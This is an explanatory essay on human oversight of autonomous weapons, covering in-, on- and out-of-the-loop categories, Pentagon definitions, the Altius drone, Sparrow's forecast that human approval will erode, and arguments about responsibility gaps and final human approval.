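# Human Oversight of Drones and Other Weapons, and Whether Autonomy Will End It

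## What it means for a person to be in or on the loop

Human oversight of weapons means that a person takes part in the decision to attack. The person may choose the target, approve a target that software has proposed, or watch a weapon that attacks by itself and stop it if something goes wrong. The crews of armed American Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan often sat on the other side of the world, but a person still decided whether to fire. Engineers have since given software more of the work, and some weapons can now complete an attack without human help after launch.

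In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow predicted that the human role would eventually pass to machines. Others answer that armed forces could settle on a hybrid, in which the machine finds, tracks and proposes targets, and a person must authorise each attack. They hope that requiring final human approval would leave someone to answer for a wrongful death. Which side is right depends on what the person at the console actually does, and armed forces, companies and campaigners describe that in slightly different terms.

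### The steps of an attack

A drone attack has roughly six steps: find a possible target, identify it, track it, decide to attack, fire, and assess the damage. The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) includes an account by Anduril, an American arms company, of a 2023 demonstration that covered all six. One soldier controlled two of Anduril's Altius drones. One carried sensors, and the other was a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles an area and destroys itself by striking a target. The pair searched for signals and located a surface-to-air missile site. The soldier marked the site as hostile and authorised a strike. Software then carried out the strike and sent the sensor drone to inspect the damage. The soldier made the decision to attack, but Anduril does not specify how much of the identification was the soldier's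 work.

Three labels describe where a person stands in this sequence. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, gives definitions that are still useful. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do both without human input. The report, written with a Harvard Law School clinic, presented the labels as a common way of dividing robotic weapons, and quoted a 2009 plan in which the US Air Force expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

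| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software or a person | Software | Software |
| Identify | Software may suggest, a person checks | Software, while a person watches | Software |
| Track | Software or a person | Software, while a person watches | Software |
| Decide | A person chooses or approves the target | Software, unless a person steps in | Software |
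| Fire | A person, or software acting on the approval | Software, unless a person calls it off | Software, and nobody can stop it |
| Assess | Software or a person | Software or a person | Software or a person |

Weapons that automate every step of an attack have existed for decades. American warships have carried Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots at incoming missiles, since 1980, and the US Navy says it performs its own "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". Even when people are "out of the loop", they still have a part in the attack, because someone built the weapon and someone chose when and where to switch it on.

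A person is in the loop if the weapon holds its fire until they approve an attack, and on the loop if it attacks unless they intervene. The difference matters most when time is short or the radio fails, because the operator may be unable to act. If an enemy jams the link, a drone that still needs approval cannot attack, but a supervised drone can carry on. Its operator is then out of the loop, even if the drone is officially classed as supervised.

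Supervision can also fail when the link works. An operator may have too little time to override the computer, or may have to watch a swarm of dozens of aircraft. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if its supervision was so limited that the person was in effect out of the loop. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer whom the report cites, supported such weapons but wanted a human override, and thought it worthless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Approval by a person in the loop is also nominal when that person lacks the time, the information or the freedom to refuse, and none of the three labels shows whether that is so.

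### The Pentagon's categories

The US Department of Defense uses different words. It issued its first policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House ordered a review in 2026, but the department appears not to have published a replacement by early December.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* points out that the directive's 2023 revision dropped the word "human"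 before "operator". The change is smaller than it looks, because the Pentagon's glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, equates semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons with "on the loop", and autonomous weapons with "out of the loop". These matches are roughly right, but they go wrong in several places.

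The Pentagon's definition of "autonomous" weapons includes those supervised by a person, so a reader who learns that an American weapon is autonomous still does not know whether a person is watching it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) noted this overlap between autonomous and supervised weapons within months of the first directive.

Semi-autonomous weapons include remotely operated armed drones, which Human Rights Watch (2023) gives as its example of the category. But the directive also allows the software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire, and steer the weapon in the last stretch of flight (terminal guidance). The operator only has to select the targets. *Losing Humanity* asked for a human command over the use of force as well as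 the choice of target, so a weapon that decides when to fire fits the Pentagon's category better than it fits the label "in the loop".

Some homing missiles stretch the idea of a person in the loop further, because they lock on to a target only after launch, when the operator may no longer be able to intervene. The Pentagon still calls them semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the missile's seeker will find only the targets the operator selected. The operator still chooses the target, but relies on a prediction about what else the seeker will detect.

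The phrase "specific target group" allows even more latitude. The Pentagon accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) considers a hard case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the drones then broke the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible. One approval can thus cover many separate strikes. A strict rule of final human approval, with a person authorising each attack, would require more than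 the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category does.

The directive's categories leave out some weapons near both extremes of human control. They do not apply to mines, which kill without anyone choosing the victim, or to munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by wire.

Outside official documents, people use the terms more loosely. Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next* reports that an audience member asked how Anduril would keep its autonomous fighter aircraft from attacking friendly forces. A company speaker promised a "human on the loop" who could "make final decisions on which targets to engage". If the aircraft must wait for those decisions, the person is in the loop rather than on it.

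### One drone in several categories

The Congressional Research Service observes that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role rather than the weapon's sophistication. The same weapon, such as the Altius, can therefore move between categories without any change to its hardware.

Anduril introduced armed versions of its Altius drone in October 2022. Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones* quotes the launch statement, in which the company called the drone autonomous and said it had demonstrated target recognition and coordinated strikes. According to Just Security, the Altius can run an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage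 or abort. Anduril similarly told The War Zone that a person orders the strike and the onboard software manages the rest.

If a commander orders the crew to approve every target, the Altius is semi-autonomous and the operator is in the loop. If the commander lets the drone attack whatever it recognises as a missile launcher while the operator watches, it becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the crew sends it on the same mission beyond radio range, nobody can intervene, and the operator is out of the loop. The airframe, warhead and recognition software could be identical in all three cases.

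The evidence about the Altius comes mostly from the company that sells it, and Just Security warns that arms makers describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The Pentagon has anticipated weapons with two modes, and it generally reviews a weapon as autonomous if its users are meant to use an autonomous mode, even if crews mostly use the other one.

That rule depends on what the department intends, however, which outsiders cannot easily observe. An investigator with the wreck of an Altius might learn what the drone could do, but would struggle to tell whether a person had approved its last target. This is becoming a practical question, as a soldier operated the armed Altius-700M during an American exercise in 2026. *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence* (Roaten, 2026) gives the drone's range as about 290 kilometres. An operator that far from the target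 knows it only through sensors and reports. Only an order keeps such a drone in one category, so a new order could move it to another in the middle of a war.

### Causing harm, being responsible and answering for it

People who want a human in the loop often say that someone must be responsible. "Responsible" has three meanings here, and a case without robots helps to separate them.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

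The men who fired caused the injuries. Ramos's order and the mistaken reports behind it were also causes, though less direct ones. A cause is anything that helped lead to the result, so a rifle or a piece of software can be one, just as a person can.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. It usually requires that the person could have known what was at stake and could have acted otherwise. Ramos made the decision and claims it as his own. It is less clear how much blame he deserves, because every report he had supported the same conclusion, and a fair-minded critic might call it an honest mistake.

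Accountability is a relation between people in which someone has to explain what happened, and others are entitled to judge and can punish, compensate or change the rules. Ramos's report to his commander began that process. According to Human Rights Watch, accountability for unlawful civilian deaths is meant to deter further unlawful killings and give victims a sense of retribution.

The three do not always occur together. A missile with a hidden defect may kill people even though nobody is to blame. A general who orders a massacre is responsible for it even if no court ever tries him. An army can also hold someone to account by punishing a junior operator who had a few seconds to approve a target and no means of checking it, even though others deserve more of the blame.

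Under the law of war, a commander is responsible for a subordinate's war crime only if he knew or should have known it was coming and failed to prevent it, or if he failed to punish it afterwards. Human Rights Watch argued that this doctrine would hold a commander liable for recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon, but not if he could not foresee what it would do. Programmers would be criminally liable only if they had intended the crime. Victims could in theory sue the manufacturer, but many would be poor and displaced, and would have to sue in a foreign court. Punishing the robot would satisfy nobody. When nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

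Human Rights Watch hoped that a person in the decision-making loop would make it easier to identify someone to hold accountable. That is plausible, since a log can record who approved an attack, but the record doesn't establish whether blaming that person is fair. We can therefore ask two questions about the weapons, wars and rules of the past half-century. Will people keep the decision to attack when speed, numbers and jamming all favor the side that lets its software attack without waiting for approval? Where they do keep it, do they have enough information, and enough freedom to refuse, to be fairly held accountable for what they approve?

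## Sparrow's prediction that human approval will be given up

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) expected armed forces to stop having a person approve attacks. He also doubted that human approval, while it lasted, would settle who was responsible for an attack. He spent most of the paper on who should stand trial when a machine does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and his answer explains why he thought the loss of human approval would matter.

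### Who would answer for a machine's crime

Sparrow was writing about future machines that would act on reasons of their own. Such a machine would have something like beliefs and desires, would revise them as it learned, and would become hard to predict, though not random. He did not object to every weapon that steers itself, and thought a "fire and forget" missile raises the same ethical questions as any other long-range weapon.

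In Sparrow's example, a machine of this kind controls an aircraft and bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It does this deliberately and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. No sensor has failed, and nobody has given a mistaken order.

Sparrow's main premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds the practical point that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the culprits. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody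 responsible. He objects to anti-personnel mines partly for the same reason.

The designers are to blame for the bombing if they were careless. But if they warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. A machine that learns can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow thinks blaming the designers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

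Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they would if an artillery shell landed in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this is fair when a weapon is merely inaccurate, but less fair when it chooses its own targets, because the officer's order no longer determines whom it attacks.

That leaves the machine, which we could hold responsible only if we could punish it. Punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy, and Sparrow believed that machines would never suffer in this way. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to die would be no better than sending soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of building them.

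Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make their own choices but understand too little to deserve punishment. Anyone who uses such a weapon either leaves nobody to answer for the deaths it causes or risks punishing an officer for something the officer could not control. He concludes that using it would be unethical. He does not apply this conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he regards as still comparable to artillery.

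### Why he expected approval to go

An armed force could avoid the problem by having a person approve every attack. In 2002 Sparrow contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme that the press had nicknamed a "robot army", and the manager quickly insisted that a person would do so. Sparrow grants that approval avoids the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but thinks it likely that "even this decision will eventually be given over to machines". He gives several reasons, some stronger than others.

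One of Sparrow's reasons for this prediction is that the pressures that lead armed forces to buy robots also favour letting the robots choose targets. Elsewhere in the paper he names two such pressures, the wish to avoid casualties and the wish to save money. The first supports his case less than he implies, because removing the operator's veto saves no soldier's life when the operator is already on another continent. The second supports it better, because every approval needs a trained person and a working link, and an army that wants thousands of drones may not want to pay for thousands of operators.

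Sparrow also expected battle to speed up, especially in the air, until the time available for decisions on which survival depends was "less than the time required for a human being to make them" and only robots could take part. This argument is persuasive for a dogfight or an incoming missile, but weak for a strike on a bridge, because the bridge will still be there if a human takes ten minutes to decide.

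Apart from speed, Sparrow points to the weakness of the radio link that human approval depends on. An enemy can jam the link, hills and weather can interrupt it, and a successful attack on the communications network could disable a whole robot force at once. A weapon that needs no link can go further and is harder to stop. (The later section on drones that attack without a link covers whether jamming has led armed forces to give up human approval in practice.) Armed forces can partly avoid the problem with the link by having a person select the target before launch, as crews already do with some homing missiles.

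Competition strengthens all these pressures. Sparrow argues that a weapon that waits for approval will tend to lose to one that does not, so once one country can field weapons that work without oversight, all others will have "a powerful incentive" to do the same. The prediction depends on this step, which is also the easiest to dispute, because governments sometimes resist such incentives. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that many states agreed in 1997 to give up anti-personnel mines. But that precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States, Russia and China never signed the mine treaty. Sharkey and Suchman (2013), who want a ban on autonomous weapons, acknowledge this in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* and list all three among the countries developing autonomous robots for war.

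Sparrow also raises a worry that applies even if the operator stays. He describes research on a cockpit computer that would interpret radar and other data for a fighter pilot and display the results as moving icons. Each icon would show what an object probably was, whether it was friend or foe, and how great a threat it posed. The pilot would still decide whether to fire, but Sparrow leaves open whether we could fairly hold the pilot responsible if the icons were wrong. He raises the same question in a note about missile defence, where he hopes for a human finger "on the button" but observes that the person would rely on a computer to separate real warheads from dummies.

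### What Sparrow said later

Sparrow was blunter in a 2010 interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*. He foresaw an "arms race to autonomy" in which armed forces would hand control to onboard software because weapons without a human controller would be deadlier and harder to destroy. He called the promise that there would always be a human in the loop a "politically expedient fiction", and thought the better military analysts knew it. He thought a human in the loop was impossible for some missions, such as hunting submarines at long range.

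Sparrow's prediction also depended on governments doing nothing effective to prevent the change, so a treaty that worked would not prove him wrong. He said governments could keep people in the loop and might have good reason to, but that this was unlikely to happen without "a concerted effort". He favoured arms control agreements, at first between pairs of rivals or within regions, that would limit robotic weapons' range, munitions, loitering time and capacity to act alone.

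Sparrow softened his position on responsibility. He said that a person who flies a drone by remote control is responsible for the killing. A machine that merely reacts to its surroundings, however sophisticated its computer, is in his view like a landmine, and whoever designed it, placed it or ordered its use is responsible. His 2007 argument concerned only a machine that makes the decision itself, and he said that no robot of the time came close to doing so. If armed forces ever did use such machines, he wanted commanders to bear strict liability, meaning that they would answer for every death whether or not they could have prevented it. He had rejected that arrangement in 2007 as unfair to the officer, but by 2010 he seems to have thought some unfairness to officers was better than having nobody answer for the deaths.

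In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow suspected that the responsibility argument depended on a stricter idea of autonomy than many real weapons would meet. He wrote that some autonomous weapons then in development probably had no agency and simply carried out the intentions of the commander who launched them. He now based his case for a ban mainly on respect. Most people think that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for that person's humanity, and he argued that such shared attitudes partly determine what counts as respect, as they do in the treatment of enemy corpses. He admitted that this made the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

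His prediction did not weaken in the same way, and he gave new reasons for it. Satellites can carry only so much data, which limits how many remotely piloted drones can fly at once. Submarines must stay out of contact to avoid detection. Operators get bored and tired and cause accidents, and they need salaries, training and medical care. He considered a proposal that a weapon should contact a person whenever it met an ethical problem it could not solve. He objected that having to "phone home" would sacrifice the speed and independence that made the weapon attractive, and that the weapon would need good ethical judgement to know when to call.

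The 2016 paper also helps identify where approval might disappear first. Sparrow conceded that machines could learn to tell military from civilian objects in air combat, under water, and against artillery and air defences, though recognising an enemy who had surrendered or was too badly damaged to fight would remain hard. He expected decisions to be fastest in air combat, and communication links are worst for submarines. Armed forces therefore have the most to gain from dropping approval in some of the places where critics will find it hardest to object. Critics can object more easily in a city full of civilians, where a tank may be a legitimate target one minute and towing a bus full of schoolchildren the next, to use an example from the 2010 interview.

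### Other early forecasts

Adams had already made this forecast in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), an article in the US Army War College's journal. Sparrow's 2016 paper cites the article to support the argument from speed.

Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics, described a more gradual process. An early account of his warnings, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Four… three… two… one… I am now authorized to use physical force!*, sets out the stages. People first fly drones by remote control. The drones then learn to patrol and find targets, which leaves people "merely granting permission", and eventually even that takes too long. Sharkey himself wrote in a newsletter article that autonomous weapons would probably arrive "piecemeal" and with little warning.

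If Sharkey is right, there may be no single moment at which a government decides to remove people, unlike in an arms race that begins when one country fields a new kind of weapon. Every official assurance of human control may be true when it is given. Sharkey and Suchman found one in a plan for 2011 to 2036, in which the Pentagon promised human control over the use of force "for the foreseeable future" while describing the advantages of greater autonomy. In Brookings' *In the Loop*, P. W. Singer, who writes about military robots, collected similar promises. The military scholar Eliot Cohen told him that "people will always want humans in the loop". Singer found that specialists and soldiers tended either to speak in such absolutes or to change the subject.

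Neither Sharkey nor Sparrow thought the outcome was inevitable. Sharkey (2012) called autonomous robot warfare "evitable", meaning governments could still avoid it. Some later military writers are more resigned. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, published by the US Marine Corps University, discusses a future "hyperwar" in which humans may make almost no decisions.

### Do autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible?

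Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps can exist. They cite the 1993 murder of a British toddler by two ten-year-olds, who were too young to be fully responsible and whose parents, they assume, could not have foreseen the crime. But they deny that child soldiers leave such a gap. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, like letting a learner drive a car alone. On this view, the officers and politicians who deploy a half-competent robot are responsible for what it does.

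That settles the case of the reckless commander, but not of one who uses a thoroughly tested weapon, has good reason to trust it, and could not have foreseen what it would do. Simpson and Müller address such cases by comparing weapons with bridges and medicines. An engineer who built a bridge to the required standard is not to blame if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. A company that sells a malaria drug may owe compensation to the rare patient who hallucinates, but it is not to blame if the drug is safe enough and worth having.

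Simpson and Müller argue that weapons could have a required standard of reliability. Public authorities would set it, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was meant for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if everyone fulfilled them and the standard allowed a robot to attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for that attack. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame and argue that it can be permissible.

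Whether it is permissible depends on how the risk is distributed. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1-in-500,000 risk of death, which gives 40 expected deaths. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. They find this objectionable because those people would be put at greater risk to make everyone else safer. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. They accept this policy because it makes everyone safer, even though some benefit more than others.

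Robots would be like the second policy if they spared one side's soldiers and also made the other side's civilians safer than an all-human army would. Simpson and Müller require robots to do this and to keep the risk to civilians as low as technology allows. Their position is "Regulate; don't ban", and they think some robots will meet both requirements, for example in air combat or against armoured vehicles.

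The argument has two weak points. First, it compares a war with robots to the same war without them. If a government starts a war because its own soldiers will be safe, the enemy's civilians would otherwise have been at peace, so the robots make them less safe. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and leave it unresolved. Second, their scheme needs a national authority, which would belong to the government that wants the weapon, to measure the risk to civilians across many attacks while the enemy changes its camouflage and perhaps hides among civilians.

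They are closer to Sparrow than they first appear, since he also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. He would probably reply that civilian deaths are not accidents when a government has accepted their rate in advance. Their best answer is that the government would then have to explain and defend that rate. The victims' relatives could question the government, though there might still be no one to punish.

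Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, challenges the gap more directly by arguing that it is incoherent to say a machine makes genuine decisions but cannot be responsible for them. In his summary for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), he says that truly autonomous machines would place far greater moral demands on us, and that if the machines are not truly autonomous, there are "no killer robots, just us". Leveringhaus (2018), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, similarly holds that the weapons only carry out targeting decisions that their programmers have made.

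Children are an awkward case for Robillard because they make real decisions without being fully responsible for them, which shows that the combination is possible. It is much less certain that any weapon resembles a child in this way, and by 2016 Sparrow himself doubted that at least some of them do. Robillard therefore seems right about weapons that follow their makers' and users' instructions in complicated ways. But "just us" may mean hundreds of programmers, testers, officers and officials, each of whom contributed a little and foresaw even less of the result. A philosopher may trace a death to all of them even though no court could convict any of them.

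These objections are not evidence against the prediction. If they are right, they may even make it more likely to come true, since they remove one reason for insisting on a human in the loop.

### What would count as evidence

Sparrow's forecast contains several claims, and a war could bear out one of them and refute another.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces remove approval | They use weapons that choose targets by themselves in attacks that a person used to approve | They keep approval even when it costs them targets and their rivals have dropped it |
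| Approval becomes nominal | Operators lack the time, information or freedom to refuse, or approve wrong targets as readily as right ones | Operators regularly catch the machine's mistakes and can refuse without penalty |
| Rivals follow the first country to remove approval | Others field similar weapons within a few years | Others could build such weapons but hold back for many years |

Sparrow's first claim is that human approval will be given up, so the best evidence for it would be an order or a combat record showing that software now makes a decision that people made before. The Phalanx gun does not show that approval is eroding, because it could fire without approval decades before Sparrow wrote. A sales brochure for a drone with an autonomous mode does not show this either, because a crew may never use that mode. The reason for the change would also matter, because dropping approval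 in response to jamming would support the argument about radio links, while dropping it to save on operators would support the argument about money. Approval might also disappear from air combat but survive in strikes on people.

Nominal approval is harder to detect. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser distinguish between apparent and actual human involvement in automated decisions, but the two can look the same to an outsider. An operator who accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 may not be checking them, or may be working with an excellent machine. To tell which, an investigator would have to know what happened when the machine was wrong. A rule that forbids armed forces to remove human approval could make nominal approval more common, because the demand for speed would remain and commanders could meet it by giving each operator more targets and less time.

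Sparrow never said when human approval would be given up. In 2007 he wrote "eventually", and in 2010 he said that reliance on humans in the loop was unlikely to last "for too much longer", which sounds like years rather than generations. Because the forecast has no deadline, people could go on approving attacks through any number of wars without proving it wrong. His argument about competition gives a fairer point from which to start judging the forecast, because in that argument the change should begin when one country becomes able to field weapons that work without oversight. If rivals then had the same technology and still kept people in the loop through a long and desperate war, it would be hard to maintain that Sparrow was right about the outcome and wrong only about the timing.

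## The proposal to keep a person's final approval in every attack

Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval would avoid the problem of responsibility for as long as armed forces kept the requirement. Supporters of a hybrid design want it to be permanent. Software would do nearly all the work of an attack, because it is faster and often more precise, but a person would have to authorise each attack before the software could carry it out.

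### How the design works

The US Army already uses a weapon that requires a person's final approval for each attack. C-RAM protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how it works. Radars detect an incoming round, and software tracks it and draws a no-fire sector around any friendly aircraft nearby. In theory, the system could then lawfully fire without a person. But an operator must first check that the object really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and then press a button. The software tracks friendly aircraft more reliably than the operator could, but the operator is there to catch problems the designers did not foresee.

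An approver has more to check when the target is a truck or a person. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's AI at 2:47 a.m. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours studying activity around the target. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

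The article proposes checks that army units could try. The operator would read aloud the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the AI model and any warning about its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. The legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military gain, and what the commander would ask if there were ten more seconds. A second person would have to authorise riskier strikes.

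If no answer comes, the weapon does not attack. This design is harder to apply when the link fails after launch, and Scharre describes three rules for that case. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that a person has already authorised, and cannot use lethal force even to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also defend itself with limited lethal force, and a "fail-deadly" weapon may attack new targets that nobody has approved. Only the fail-safe rule preserves human approval of every attack. Even under that rule, nobody can call off the strike if a bus parks beside the target. Armed forces could reduce that risk by making approvals expire after a few minutes, though they would waste some drones.

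### Centaur warfighting

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this division of labour "centaur warfighting". The name comes from chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted a form of the game in which a person and a program play as a team. The program checks for blunders and opportunities, and the person manages the strategy and chooses the move. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams played better than people or programs alone. He expected the same of weapons, because software is precise but can fail badly in conditions its designers did not plan for, while people are less precise but adapt.

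He distinguishes three roles that a person can play in an attack. An essential operator performs a task the weapon needs to hit its target. A moral agent judges whether destroying the target is worth the likely harm. A fail-safe stops the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. An airman on board steered it using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the airman steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. The same person had steered the weapon, made the moral judgement and decided to abort. Software can increasingly do the steering, but Scharre thinks the other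 two tasks would be far harder to automate.

Scharre also argues for approval on engineering grounds. A faulty autonomous weapon could repeat its mistake until it ran out of ammunition. If each attack needs a separate approval, a person has a chance to notice the first mistake before the weapon makes a second. He compares the approver to the circuit breakers that halt trading when a financial market crashes.

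Most supporters would allow exceptions. Scharre accepts supervised weapons as a defence against large salvos of missiles, and counted at least 30 countries that had them. Ramos wants people to decide in ground combat, where a child crouching by the road may be playing or planting a bomb, but thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon could kill. The proposal would exempt urgent defence and let commanders waive the rule if they notified Congress. Opponents of autonomous weapons propose the strictest version. The philosopher Peter Asaro, for example, insists that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens.

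### How approval is meant to close the responsibility gap

A person can press the button without controlling the attack. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two further conditions for control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory of free will on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia may fail the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. The two philosophers apply both tests to people and machines acting together.

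Their first condition is *tracking*. The whole system, including its operators, must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If a commander would not attack a house with children in it, the system must detect any children who are there, must not report children who are not, and must act accordingly. Being right by luck is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. A weapon that recognised missile launchers by the forest around them would have the same defect, and a hundred correct strikes in forests would not reveal it.

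The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may justly blame them for its effects. This person need not be present when the weapon strikes. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, responsibility for a strike may lie with an officer who launched the weapon hours before, or with an engineer.

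The same person has to meet both halves of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does, which leaves a responsibility gap even though everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do.

Final approval could help meet both conditions. If an approver sees children and refuses, the system responds to a reason that the software missed. The attack can also be traced to an approver who knows the software's weaknesses and knows that the decision is theirs. But on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, merely having a person approve each attack is not enough for control, and control does not always have to be exercised at the last moment. Approval helps most when nobody could have predicted at launch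 what the weapon would find.

There is also a legal argument for approval, based on the doctrine of command responsibility. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, require commanders to prevent and report breaches of the law by people under their command. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate breaks the law. Software cannot commit a crime, so when an autonomous weapon kills civilians, there may be no crime that its commander failed to prevent.

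If a person must approve every attack, the commander again acts through a human subordinate. A lieutenant who approves a strike on people she knows to be civilians commits a war crime. A colonel who knew she did such things and let her keep approving strikes may also be criminally responsible.

Criminal law is less useful for holding an approver accountable for a mistake. A war crime conviction usually requires knowledge or intent, so an approver who mistakes a grain truck for a missile launcher would usually not be guilty of one. Courts judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Accountability for a mistaken strike would therefore usually mean an investigation, discipline or compensation rather than a trial.

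### What the approver needs

For blame to be fair, approvers need knowledge, time and the power to refuse, and investigators need a record that shows whether the approvers had all three.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, hold that operators need enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that an attack is lawful. A confidence score gives them little of that information. If a score of 0.94 is accurate, about six in every hundred recommendations with that score are wrong. But the score may be accurate only in conditions similar to those in the software's training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Maven, a Pentagon system that recognises objects in images. Its developers had trained it on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it worked badly in Ukraine until they added satellite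 images of Ukraine.

An approver who sees only a label and a number cannot tell whether the software is operating in unfamiliar conditions. Seeing the evidence against the target would be more useful. Ramos thinks his firefight might have ended differently if software had flagged contradictions in the information he was receiving.

How much time an approver needs depends on the question. The airman over Kosovo had about nine seconds to decide after the picture sharpened, which was enough to recognise a church. It takes longer to judge whether a man on a roof is a fighter, or whether a target justifies the risk to the family next door. Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its five-second minimum on research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. But one of the two studies it cites tested drivers of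 automated cars in a laboratory, and cars on a road are easier to interpret than people in a war. The group also writes that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. It defends the figure as the least that might work, and says that operators also need training and a well-designed display. The Australian commander in The Cove's story has to improvise even with 90 seconds.

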